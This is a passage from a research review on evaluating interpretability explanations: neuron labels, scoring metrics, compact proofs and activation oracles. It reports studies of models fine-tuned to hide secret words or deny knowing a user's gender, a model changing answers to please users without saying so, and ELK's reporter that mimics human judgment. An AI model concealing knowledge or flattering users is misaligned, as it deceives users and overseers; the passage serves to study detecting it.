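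One could also restrict which parts of an activation a map may mix. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from an activation whose entries already fall into blocks, one for each variable of an algorithm that the network is known to match. They conclude that a researcher can apply any invertible function within each block, however nonlinear, and move entries around while keeping track of their blocks, and be certain to preserve the match whatever the algorithm. Any other re-coding breaks the match for at least one algorithm.

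Their example of a harmful re-coding again uses XOR. Take two bits *x*₁ and *x*₂, each in its own block, and replace them with *y*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means setting *y*₁ to the current value of *y*₂, so an edit to one variable depends on the value of the other, as it did in the circuit that stored only *B*₁ and the answer.

The theorem's guarantee depends on whether a map mixes blocks, rather than on whether it is linear, which is what the debate has focused on. It covers a very nonlinear function within one block, but it does not cover a rotation that mixes two blocks, even though a rotation is linear. But the theorem assumes that the blocks and a valid match are given, and the alignment map is supposed to find them.

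The result may be more useful for comparing networks. Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference network and ten others on synthetic data with two known blocks, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately. They edited a block in the reference network, used a simple map between matching blocks to transfer the edit to each of the four, and got close to the intended effect every time. A contrived alignment probably wouldn't transfer between independently trained networks, though nobody has tried the method on large networks.

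Researchers can also make the score stricter. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested which of more than thirty measures could distinguish correct explanations from faulty ones. They used ten systems whose correct high-level explanation is already known, including a gas of simulated particles and a 1970s microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor, and made faulty explanations for each. In six further tests, each built around one subtle fault, interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults.

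Part of the trouble is that interchange-intervention accuracy looks only at the final output. It also takes for granted that the parts of the system left out of the explanation make no difference. The replacement that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, is the average over many interventions of

*D*(values in the algorithm, τ(values in the system))

where τ translates the system's state into the algorithm's variables and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of values are. The comparison can include intermediate variables. Some of the interventions also put random noise into the parts that the explanation leaves out, and if the result changes, those parts mattered after all. This measure detected all six faults, and for most systems it needed only about 30 interventions. Without the noise it missed two of the six.

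The noise would probably expose the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof. That map is built to give the right answers only for mixtures of serial numbers that belong to real inputs, so a random number in a spare entry would lead to an arbitrary answer. But Méloux and colleagues evaluate maps that someone has already supplied, and they concede that a contrived map could pass if it were complex enough.

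## Can an explanation be checked without trusting the model that wrote it?

An alignment map is hard to judge because researchers train it on the same kind of swap they later use to score it. A short description in words is easier to test. If someone proposes that a neuron in a language model responds to words about railways, anybody can run the model on new text and see whether the neuron does. In 2023 a team at OpenAI started producing such descriptions in bulk, using one language model to write them and another to test them.

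### Labels that predict activity

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. A neuron has a single number, its activity, for each token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each neuron the method takes three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and find the excerpts where the neuron is most active. Show them to GPT-4 with the activity written next to each token, and ask for a short label.
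2. Give the label and some other excerpts, without the activities, to a simulator. This is another language model (GPT-4 again, in this case), which predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Suppose GPT-4 proposes "words about railways" for a neuron, and a rival label is "verbs of motion". On a text of five tokens, the numbers might look like this:

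| Token | Actual activity | Predicted from "words about railways" | Predicted from "verbs of motion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| station | 6 | 5 | 0 |

If *a*ₜ is the actual activity at token *t*, *p*ₜ is the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σ(*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²)

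For the railway label, both averages are 3. The numerator is 9 + 35 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 65 and the denominator is √(56 × 80) ≈ 66.9, so *r* ≈ 0.97. For "verbs of motion", the numerator is −20 and *r* ≈ −0.30. The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged.

Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of them were not very interesting neurons. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neuron's activity on them.

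This is probably the strongest case for the output-only view. Nobody knows how GPT-4 arrives at a label, but the label is a claim about numbers that GPT-2 XL produces, and those numbers don't depend on who wrote it. "Words about railways" would still score 0.97 if a person had proposed it or chosen it at random. If GPT-4 had written the label only because trains are common in its training data, the predictions would fail. As with a machine-checked proof, we don't need to understand how the label was found if the check is sound.

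Another simple control is to give the simulator a different neuron's label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, did this for 400 of OpenAI's neurons, using a commercial model called Jev as the simulator. The average correlation was 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the labels carry some information, but not much.

### Who reads the label

This check is weaker than a proof checker's, because the simulator is a language model that has to interpret the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that more than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only toppings. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not cover question marks.

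The score therefore depends on both the label and the simulator. A good label can score badly because the simulator misinterprets it. Two copies of GPT-4 might also associate a label with the same unstated meaning, one that a human reader would not guess, and the label would then score well despite being less legible to people than the score suggests.

One precaution is to use unrelated models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. Another is to replace the simulator with people. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen budgeted about $2.20 to check one label for one neuron in a crowdsourced study, which paid for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. Oikarinen still expected an error of 20% to 25% in the estimated correlations. At the same price, checking one label for every neuron in GPT-2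 XL would cost about $676,000.

### Rare inputs and causes

Huang and colleagues audited the labels that should have been the best. By their count, roughly 1,700 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and they took 300 of these. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and wrote a sentence containing each one. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them.

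On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not help identify the better labels. Their correlation with F1 within this group was −0.1, though all of them lay between 0.8 and 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

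Such errors can survive because of how OpenAI chose the test excerpts. A score came from ten excerpts, five where the neuron was most active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the test reveals this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

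1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

or about 0.05% if one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001". The label would nearly always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoid this by building test sentences from the label itself, so that half of them would contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron stores the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Researchers use the same kind of swap to test alignment maps. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a relevant label scored, swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and compared the effect with that of swapping random neurons. On most tasks the effects hardly differed, though labels about numbers did somewhat better than chance. They found no task on which swapping a single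 neuron changed the model's behaviour.

Huang and colleagues were able to choose better neurons without the labels. When they ranked the first layer's neurons by how closely their activity followed the relevant words, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect. So the information was spread over hundreds of neurons, and the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

OpenAI had already warned about this. A neuron that is active on full stops could be preparing a capital letter for the next word, or it could be counting sentences. It would get the same label and score in either case, because the method relates its activity only to the input text.

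A high score doesn't show that the target model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to features that sparse autoencoders learned from language models with random weights, and often got scores similar to those for trained models. The labels may still have been accurate. A feature in a random network can be active on words about railways, because random weights still produce different activations for different words. But the label then describes a pattern in the input that serves no purpose in the network.

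### Cheaper scores

Sparse autoencoders also made labelling much more work, since a dictionary can have far more features than the model has neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the largest Llama 3.1 models could easily have hundreds of millions of features to explain. Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict an activation for every token.

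Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, replaced simulation with an easier task called detection. A language model reads the label and a few excerpts, then picks out those in which the feature should be active. The researchers estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Detection scores, averaged with those from a related test, had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

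Detection depends heavily on which inactive excerpts the test includes. EleutherAI's example is a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, but random excerpts rarely contain "stop", so a model using this label would still classify nearly all of them correctly. If every inactive excerpt contained "stop" in some other context, the model would get them all wrong. It would still classify the active excerpts correctly, so its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) would fall from nearly 100% to 50%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore includes harder cases, in which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

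In fuzzing, a related test from EleutherAI, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the test-taker decides whether they are the ones the label describes. Chen showed that someone can pass it without reading the label. In a public collection of fuzzing tests for GPT-2, the correctly marked excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and the wrongly marked ones had 3.6. A rule based only on counting marks, and set using the number of marks in wrongly marked excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 83.8%.

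When Chen rebuilt the tests with matching numbers of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, while the score of the one original scorer Chen could rerun barely changed. So that scorer had probably been reading the labels all along, though its score alone could not have shown this. Chen found the flaw by working through the code that builds the tests, which anyone can read. The flaw would have been much harder to find if a neural network had chosen the marks.

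OpenAI's simulation scores have a similar weakness. On the 400 neurons in Chen's sample, GPT-4's simulator had an average correlation of 0.160. Someone who knew only the neuron's average activation in each excerpt would have scored 0.288.

Scores for single features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the model writing the labels and the wording. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. In a small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. For every metric except fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as often as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable metric overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of change.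 Average scores varied much less, so they are more reliable than the score of any one label.

### Agents that run experiments

Since 2025, the best methods have used an agent, a language model that can use tools. The agent proposes a label for a feature, designs inputs to test it, runs them through the target model and revises the label. *SAGE* (2025) does this with several competing labels for each feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), the agent tests each proposed label by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched texts that should not. If two different labels do about equally well, the agent reports both.

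This removes the simulator from the central test. A language model still classifies which texts the label covers, but the prediction is checked against the target model's activity. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a label by combining two rates: how often the feature is active on texts that the label covers, and how often it stays inactive on texts just outside the label. On 100 features of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, the paper's agent scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%. The agent's score may be somewhat inflated, because when a label fails, the agent can rewrite the test texts as well as the label, and it keeps the best of up to ten rounds.

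Their agent also amplifies each feature and records which words become more likely. This addresses the complaint that labels ignore a feature's effects. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. One feature was active on text about tourism and promoted destination names, such as Malibu and Puglia. Another was active on "progress" and promoted British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry", which have no apparent connection to it. For most of these features, a perfect input label would leave out a good part of what the feature does.

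The agent then writes a sentence linking the two sides, and a language model judge rates the link from 1 to 5. Two researchers who rated 40 of these links mostly agreed with the judge. But people and models can both be convinced by a link that plays no part in the computation, so the ratings test plausibility more than faithfulness.

A different approach is to change the target model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models in which only a few neurons can be active at a time. Labels for 100 of their neurons reached an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts equally well. Guessing gives 0.5.

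### Models trained to explain themselves

Running experiments for every question is slow, so some researchers train a model to predict what the experiments would show. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, start with an external procedure *T*, which produces an answer *T*(*M*, *q*) to a question *q* about a target model *M*. They then train an explainer to give the same answer, by minimising the average of

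−log *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the explainer gives to the procedure's answer. They used three types of question.

The first type of question is about what kind of input activates a feature, and the answers are labels from a public database. The second is about what happens to the output if someone replaces part of an activation. In "Paris is the capital of", for instance, swapping in the activation for "Rome" may change the answer from "France" to "Italy". The third is about whether removing part of the input would change the answer, where the input was a multiple-choice question ending with a hint such as "Hint: B". For the first two types, the explainer receives a list of numbers from the target model along with the question, which makes it similar to the verbaliser.

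Li and colleagues tested on cases that they had kept out of training, and compared an explainer built from the target model with one built from a different model of the same size:

| Question | Target model | Explainer built from the target | Explainer built from another model | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? (similarity to the known label) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
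| What happens if this activation changes? (% exactly right) | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| What happens without the hint? (% exactly right) | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The target model was the better explainer every time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. But close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B, including its predecessor Llama 3 8B, described its features just as well as it did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after Li and colleagues trained a map between the two models' activations. On this task, the advantage seems to come from similar activations, which make the input easier for the explainer to read, rather than from anything like self-knowledge.

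That can't explain the result for hints, because the explainer gets only text there. Perhaps a copy of the target model can partly work out its own answer with and without the hint, while a different model has to learn from examples how the target behaves.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how general this is. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model to predict how each would respond to altered inputs. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that outside models predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even when those models are stronger. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) cites another negative result, that models predict their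 own sampling temperature (the setting for how random their output is) no better than they predict that of other models.

On the output-only view, the source of an explainer's advantage hardly matters if its answers are right. It is harder to decide how far to trust answers that nobody has checked. The procedure *T* is itself imperfect. When a simulator scored the database's feature labels, they got 43.3 out of 100, slightly below the 45.1 for the explainer trained on them. Li and colleagues write that such explanations "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios". For questions about changed activations or missing hints, validation takes only a couple of runs of the target model. Researchers can then use the explainer to decide quickly which experiments are worth running, and rely on the experiments for evidence.

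### Explanations as proofs

All of these checks use samples, and a label can always fail on an input that nobody tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an explanation into a guarantee that covers every input. They studied 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

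The explanation is that the attention head puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies that number to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest usually dominates. The order hardly matters.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that takes a model's weights and computes a figure for its accuracy. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this figure is never higher than the true accuracy. The researchers use the explanation to identify which parts of the computation they can simplify. For everything the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the worst possible values.

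A wrong explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. If the attention head did not attend more to large numbers, a program that assumed it did would return a low figure, perhaps zero, but the figure would still be correct. This holds whether a person, a language model or a random process came up with the explanation.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the program, which use the explanation to different degrees. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

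| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 99.92% | about 2⁴⁷ |
| The model's division into separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 95.3% | about 2²⁵ |
| Also the steady growth of attention with the size of a number | 70.2% | about 2²¹ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 34.9% | about 2²¹ |

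A little understanding makes the proof some four million times cheaper and costs less than five percentage points. After that, the guarantee weakens quickly.

The reason is that checking each part separately can add up worst cases that never occur together. Suppose that when some hidden quantity is high, one part of a model adds 5 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 5. When the quantity is low, neither part does anything. The total effect is always zero, but a program that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 for the first and −5 for the second, a total of −5, as if the quantity were high and low at once. Gross and colleagues removed some of this error by moving what the parts have in common into a single term, which explains the difference between the last two rows.

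A proof counts in an explanation's favour when it is both short and tight. A tight guarantee alone isn't evidence, because running the model on every input gives the tightest guarantee without any explanation. Among proofs that treat the attention pattern as depending on a single factor, the guarantee was tighter for models in which this was closer to the truth, even when the proofs were equally long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend compact proofs for grading any explanation of a mechanism, whatever method produced it, on both accuracy and simplicity.

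Few explanations can be tested this way, however, because someone has to state exactly what the model should do. That is easy for "output the largest number" but may be impossible for a label such as "words about railways". Partly for this reason, Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead of English.

The size of the network is the other obstacle. A trained network contains many small irregularities that look like noise. They mostly cancel out in practice, but anyone writing a proof has to assume they combine in the worst way unless someone can show why they don't. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each matrix in the attention calculation of a single-layer model, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Slides from a 2024 talk at the Topos Institute list noise, exponential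 growth with the number of layers, and getting AI to write the proofs among the open problems. Gross and colleagues suggest that it may help to assume typical errors instead of the worst ones, but this would produce an estimate rather than a guarantee.

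## When a language model describes activations, whose knowledge does it report?

Researchers can test a neuron's label by running the target model on new text. A verbaliser's description is harder to test because it is about one activation from one run, and researchers usually want a description when they don't know what the activation contains. If the verbaliser describes *h* as coming from a French sentence about a train to Lyon, it may have decoded all of those details from *h*, or it may have decoded only "Lyon" and inferred the rest.

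### Putting an activation in place of a word

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, and every layer then produces a list of the same length at each position, called an activation. A researcher can therefore take an activation from the middle of one run and insert it into another run, where a word's numbers would normally go. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a general method. To find out what an activation contains, someone could write "The language of X is", put the activation in place of X, and let the model finish the sentence. The project page shows how to identify the word behind an activation. The prompt gives a few examples of repeated words, so when the researcher inserts the activation for "CEO", the model tends to write "CEO". *SelfIE* (2024) describes a similar method in which a model explains its own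 activations in ordinary language.

Neither method needs training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target model. But ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to process a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So in 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a verbaliser to do this, using a dataset called LatentQA. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the researchers gave the target model a prompt that assigned it some attribute, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations. They paired these with a question about the attribute and the right answer, both written by a commercial language model. They then trained the verbaliser to give that answer from the activations.

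In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used much broader training data. Of their million examples, about 64,000 came from LatentQA and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive or a statement was true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place the activation came from. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end processor.

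An oracle's prompt contains a row of question marks as placeholders, followed by the researcher's question. At each placeholder *i*, early in the oracle's layers, the method adds an activation *v*ᵢ from the target model to the oracle's own activation *h*ᵢ:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ / ‖*v*ᵢ‖

The fraction keeps the direction of *v*ᵢ and discards its length, and the factor in front gives the result the same length as *h*ᵢ. This puts activations from different layers, which can have very different lengths, on the same scale.

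Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained a little further) to keep a secret. In a game called Taboo, each of 20 models gives hints about its own secret word but never writes it. The researchers asked each model for its word, recorded the activations, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Because the question was the same every time, an oracle that ignored the activations could be right for at most one model in 20, or 5%.

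The oracles also identified a user's gender 97% of the time from models that had learned it in fine-tuning and would deny knowing it. On a third task, recovering a hidden instruction, they scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Getting the target model to finish a sentence such as "The secret is", without using its activations, worked better on this task.

In the last test, an audit, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful material such as risky financial advice, then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both versions of the model, and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method, which means it identified the subject but not that anything was wrong with the advice.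 Karvonen and colleagues think a higher score may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

These are good results for a tool that was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up understanding to get them, and call the approach "black-box interpretability". They also report that the oracle's guesses are often wrong and that it doesn't indicate which ones are uncertain.

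### Two kinds of reporter

The worry about guessing predates all of these tools. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Under some plans, a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the picture still looks fine. But to predict that picture accurately, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. So they consider adding a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

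People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters do equally well on those. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into terms that people use. The human simulator extracts only the actions and the video from that state, and predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both give the same answer whenever that person would be right. They disagree only when the tampering would fool the person, which is when people need the reporter. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower training loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

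Verbalisers have the same problem. A language model wrote the LatentQA answers from the prompts, without seeing any activations. A verbaliser can therefore get the training answers right by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering as any reader of the prompt would. Researchers call this text inversion. Activation Oracles are directly trained to do it, since the task in 60% of their training examples is to produce nearby text.

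Requiring a reporter's answers to vary with the internal state would not rule this out. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a "random seed" to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible after seeing the video. Its answers would then change whenever the state changed, without translating any of it. So a verbaliser can make things up even if its paragraph depends on *h* and therefore meets the condition that separates Hacking's digitised cell from the painted one.

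A verbaliser can also mix the target model's knowledge with its own inferences. In a post about the oracles, Anthropic, where some of their developers work, gives the example of a target model that represents various details about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and present it as the target model's. A simpler case is a nonlinear probe that computes XOR from two bits the model stores, when the model itself has not computed it.

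### Answers that needed only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers report anything that a reader of the input text could not. They started with a set of questions that earlier papers had used to show that verbalisers work. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

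As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, with no activations. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over activations from the first 15 layers:

| Question | Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| The country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
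| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The trained verbaliser did better than the baseline only on the two questions about athletes. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

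Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. Following earlier work, Li and colleagues inserted the activation at each of the verbaliser's layers and counted Patchscopes as correct if any attempt gave the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. If the attempts were independent and each had only a 2% chance of being right, at least one would be right 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48% of the time.

Equal scores show that these questions can't be used to determine whether the trained verbaliser was only reading the text. The answer that the dollar is the currency of the United States could have come from the target model, the verbaliser or the researcher, because the fact is widely known.

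Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion could account for the scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructions to ordinary Llama 3.1 and asked the same questions. Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the trained verbaliser at the same layer. A verbaliser that only reconstructed the text and answered from general knowledge could therefore have produced the published results. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, that activations generally contain as much information as the sentence they came from.

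Verbalisers also seem to depend on activations being similar to their own. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 0.20 on questions it could have answered easily from the text.

### Invented people

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model had. They invented people with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, wrote biographies and interviews for them, and fine-tuned the target model on these texts. The verbaliser never saw them. There were three versions of the data. In one, the attributes suited the names. In another, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the last they made up the names and the attributes entirely. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes:

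| Facts the target model learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time when countries suited the names, and 3% of the time after the countries were shuffled. It appears to have been guessing from the names. In a similar dataset that Karvonen and colleagues built, Ahmed Hassan comes from Egypt before the shuffle and from Italy after it, but a guess based on his name would be Egypt both times. Li and colleagues found direct evidence of such guessing when they gave the verbaliser the activations of a model that had learned the shuffled facts. Its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

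The zeros in the last row are the most quoted result, but they may slightly understate how well the verbaliser reads activations. It would have had to write made-up words it had never seen, which might be impossible even if the activation represented them. The shuffled facts used ordinary words, so the failure there is harder to explain this way.

Next, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the verbaliser on invented people too. This time they used 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, which left enough examples of each value to train a linear probe for comparison. They also ran the reverse test, in which only the verbaliser had learned about the people.

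| | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models learned the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Only the verbaliser learned the facts | 0.37 | 0.27 | – |

The verbaliser's accuracy was no lower when the target model knew nothing about these people. If the verbaliser had been reading the target model's knowledge, removing that knowledge should have lowered its accuracy. Li and colleagues say that a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero in the reverse test. That seems too strict, because with ten possible answers a guess is right about one time in ten, and Patchscopes gets many guesses.

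The linear probe complicates the other results because it scored only 0.25 despite having labelled examples to learn from. Li and colleagues think the probe's correct answers are more likely to come from the activations, but the activations can't have contained much for it to read. A fact can be stored in a model's weights without appearing in its activations. The prompt "My name is Ahmed Hassan" gives a model no particular reason to retrieve Ahmed Hassan's favourite board game. If the model doesn't retrieve it, an accurate verbaliser can't name the game and should say that the activation doesn't contain this information.

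In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, which is close to guessing. This also suggests that verbalisers' low scores may partly reflect information missing from the activations. Missing information can't explain the reverse test, where the verbaliser supplied facts that the target model had never learned.

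Li and colleagues' models all had about 8 billion parameters, like those in the work they were criticising, and nearly all their tests were questions and answers. They leave open whether larger models would do better. Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results with broader training. On shuffled attributes, the accuracy of their openly available models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full million examples. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic's commercial model, reached 35%, although broader training made no clear difference to its accuracy.

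Li and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require fine-tuning. Researchers could collect questions to which the target model and the verbaliser give different answers. If the verbaliser switches to the target model's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. A verbaliser that used the activations as a random seed would also change its answers, but the new answers would match the target's only by chance.

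### Oracles without activations

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried the released oracles on Alibaba's open Qwen models, mostly to learn what a model is thinking while it reasons step by step. About half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations". More specific answers were often false. For example, while the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

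They then designed three tasks where text inversion could not help:

- The target model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the number. It kept giving "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.
- The target model had changed its answer to please the user, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The oracle had to pick out these cases from ones where the user had expressed no preference. It had an AUC of 0.60 at best, where AUC is the chance that a case of the first kind gets a higher score than a case of the second kind, and 0.50 is guessing. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but only on the examples used to train it.
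- The target model was working on a puzzle that lacked some essential information, and the oracle had to notice this.

For the puzzles, they collected 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". They had the oracle read each phrase twice, once from a model working on the complete puzzle and once from a model working on the incomplete one. They spliced the same words into both, so only the model's state differed. The oracle gave the same verdict both times for 53 of the 54 phrases. It also wrongly reported missing information in 59% of the phrases from complete puzzles. Without a probe to show whether the two states differed in a way that any tool could read, it is unclear how much of the failure is the oracle's.

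The simplest control in the study was to run the oracle with no activations at all. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political events, although the models know about them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle three questions on each of three such topics, to see whether it would detect that the target model was censoring itself:

| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
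|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

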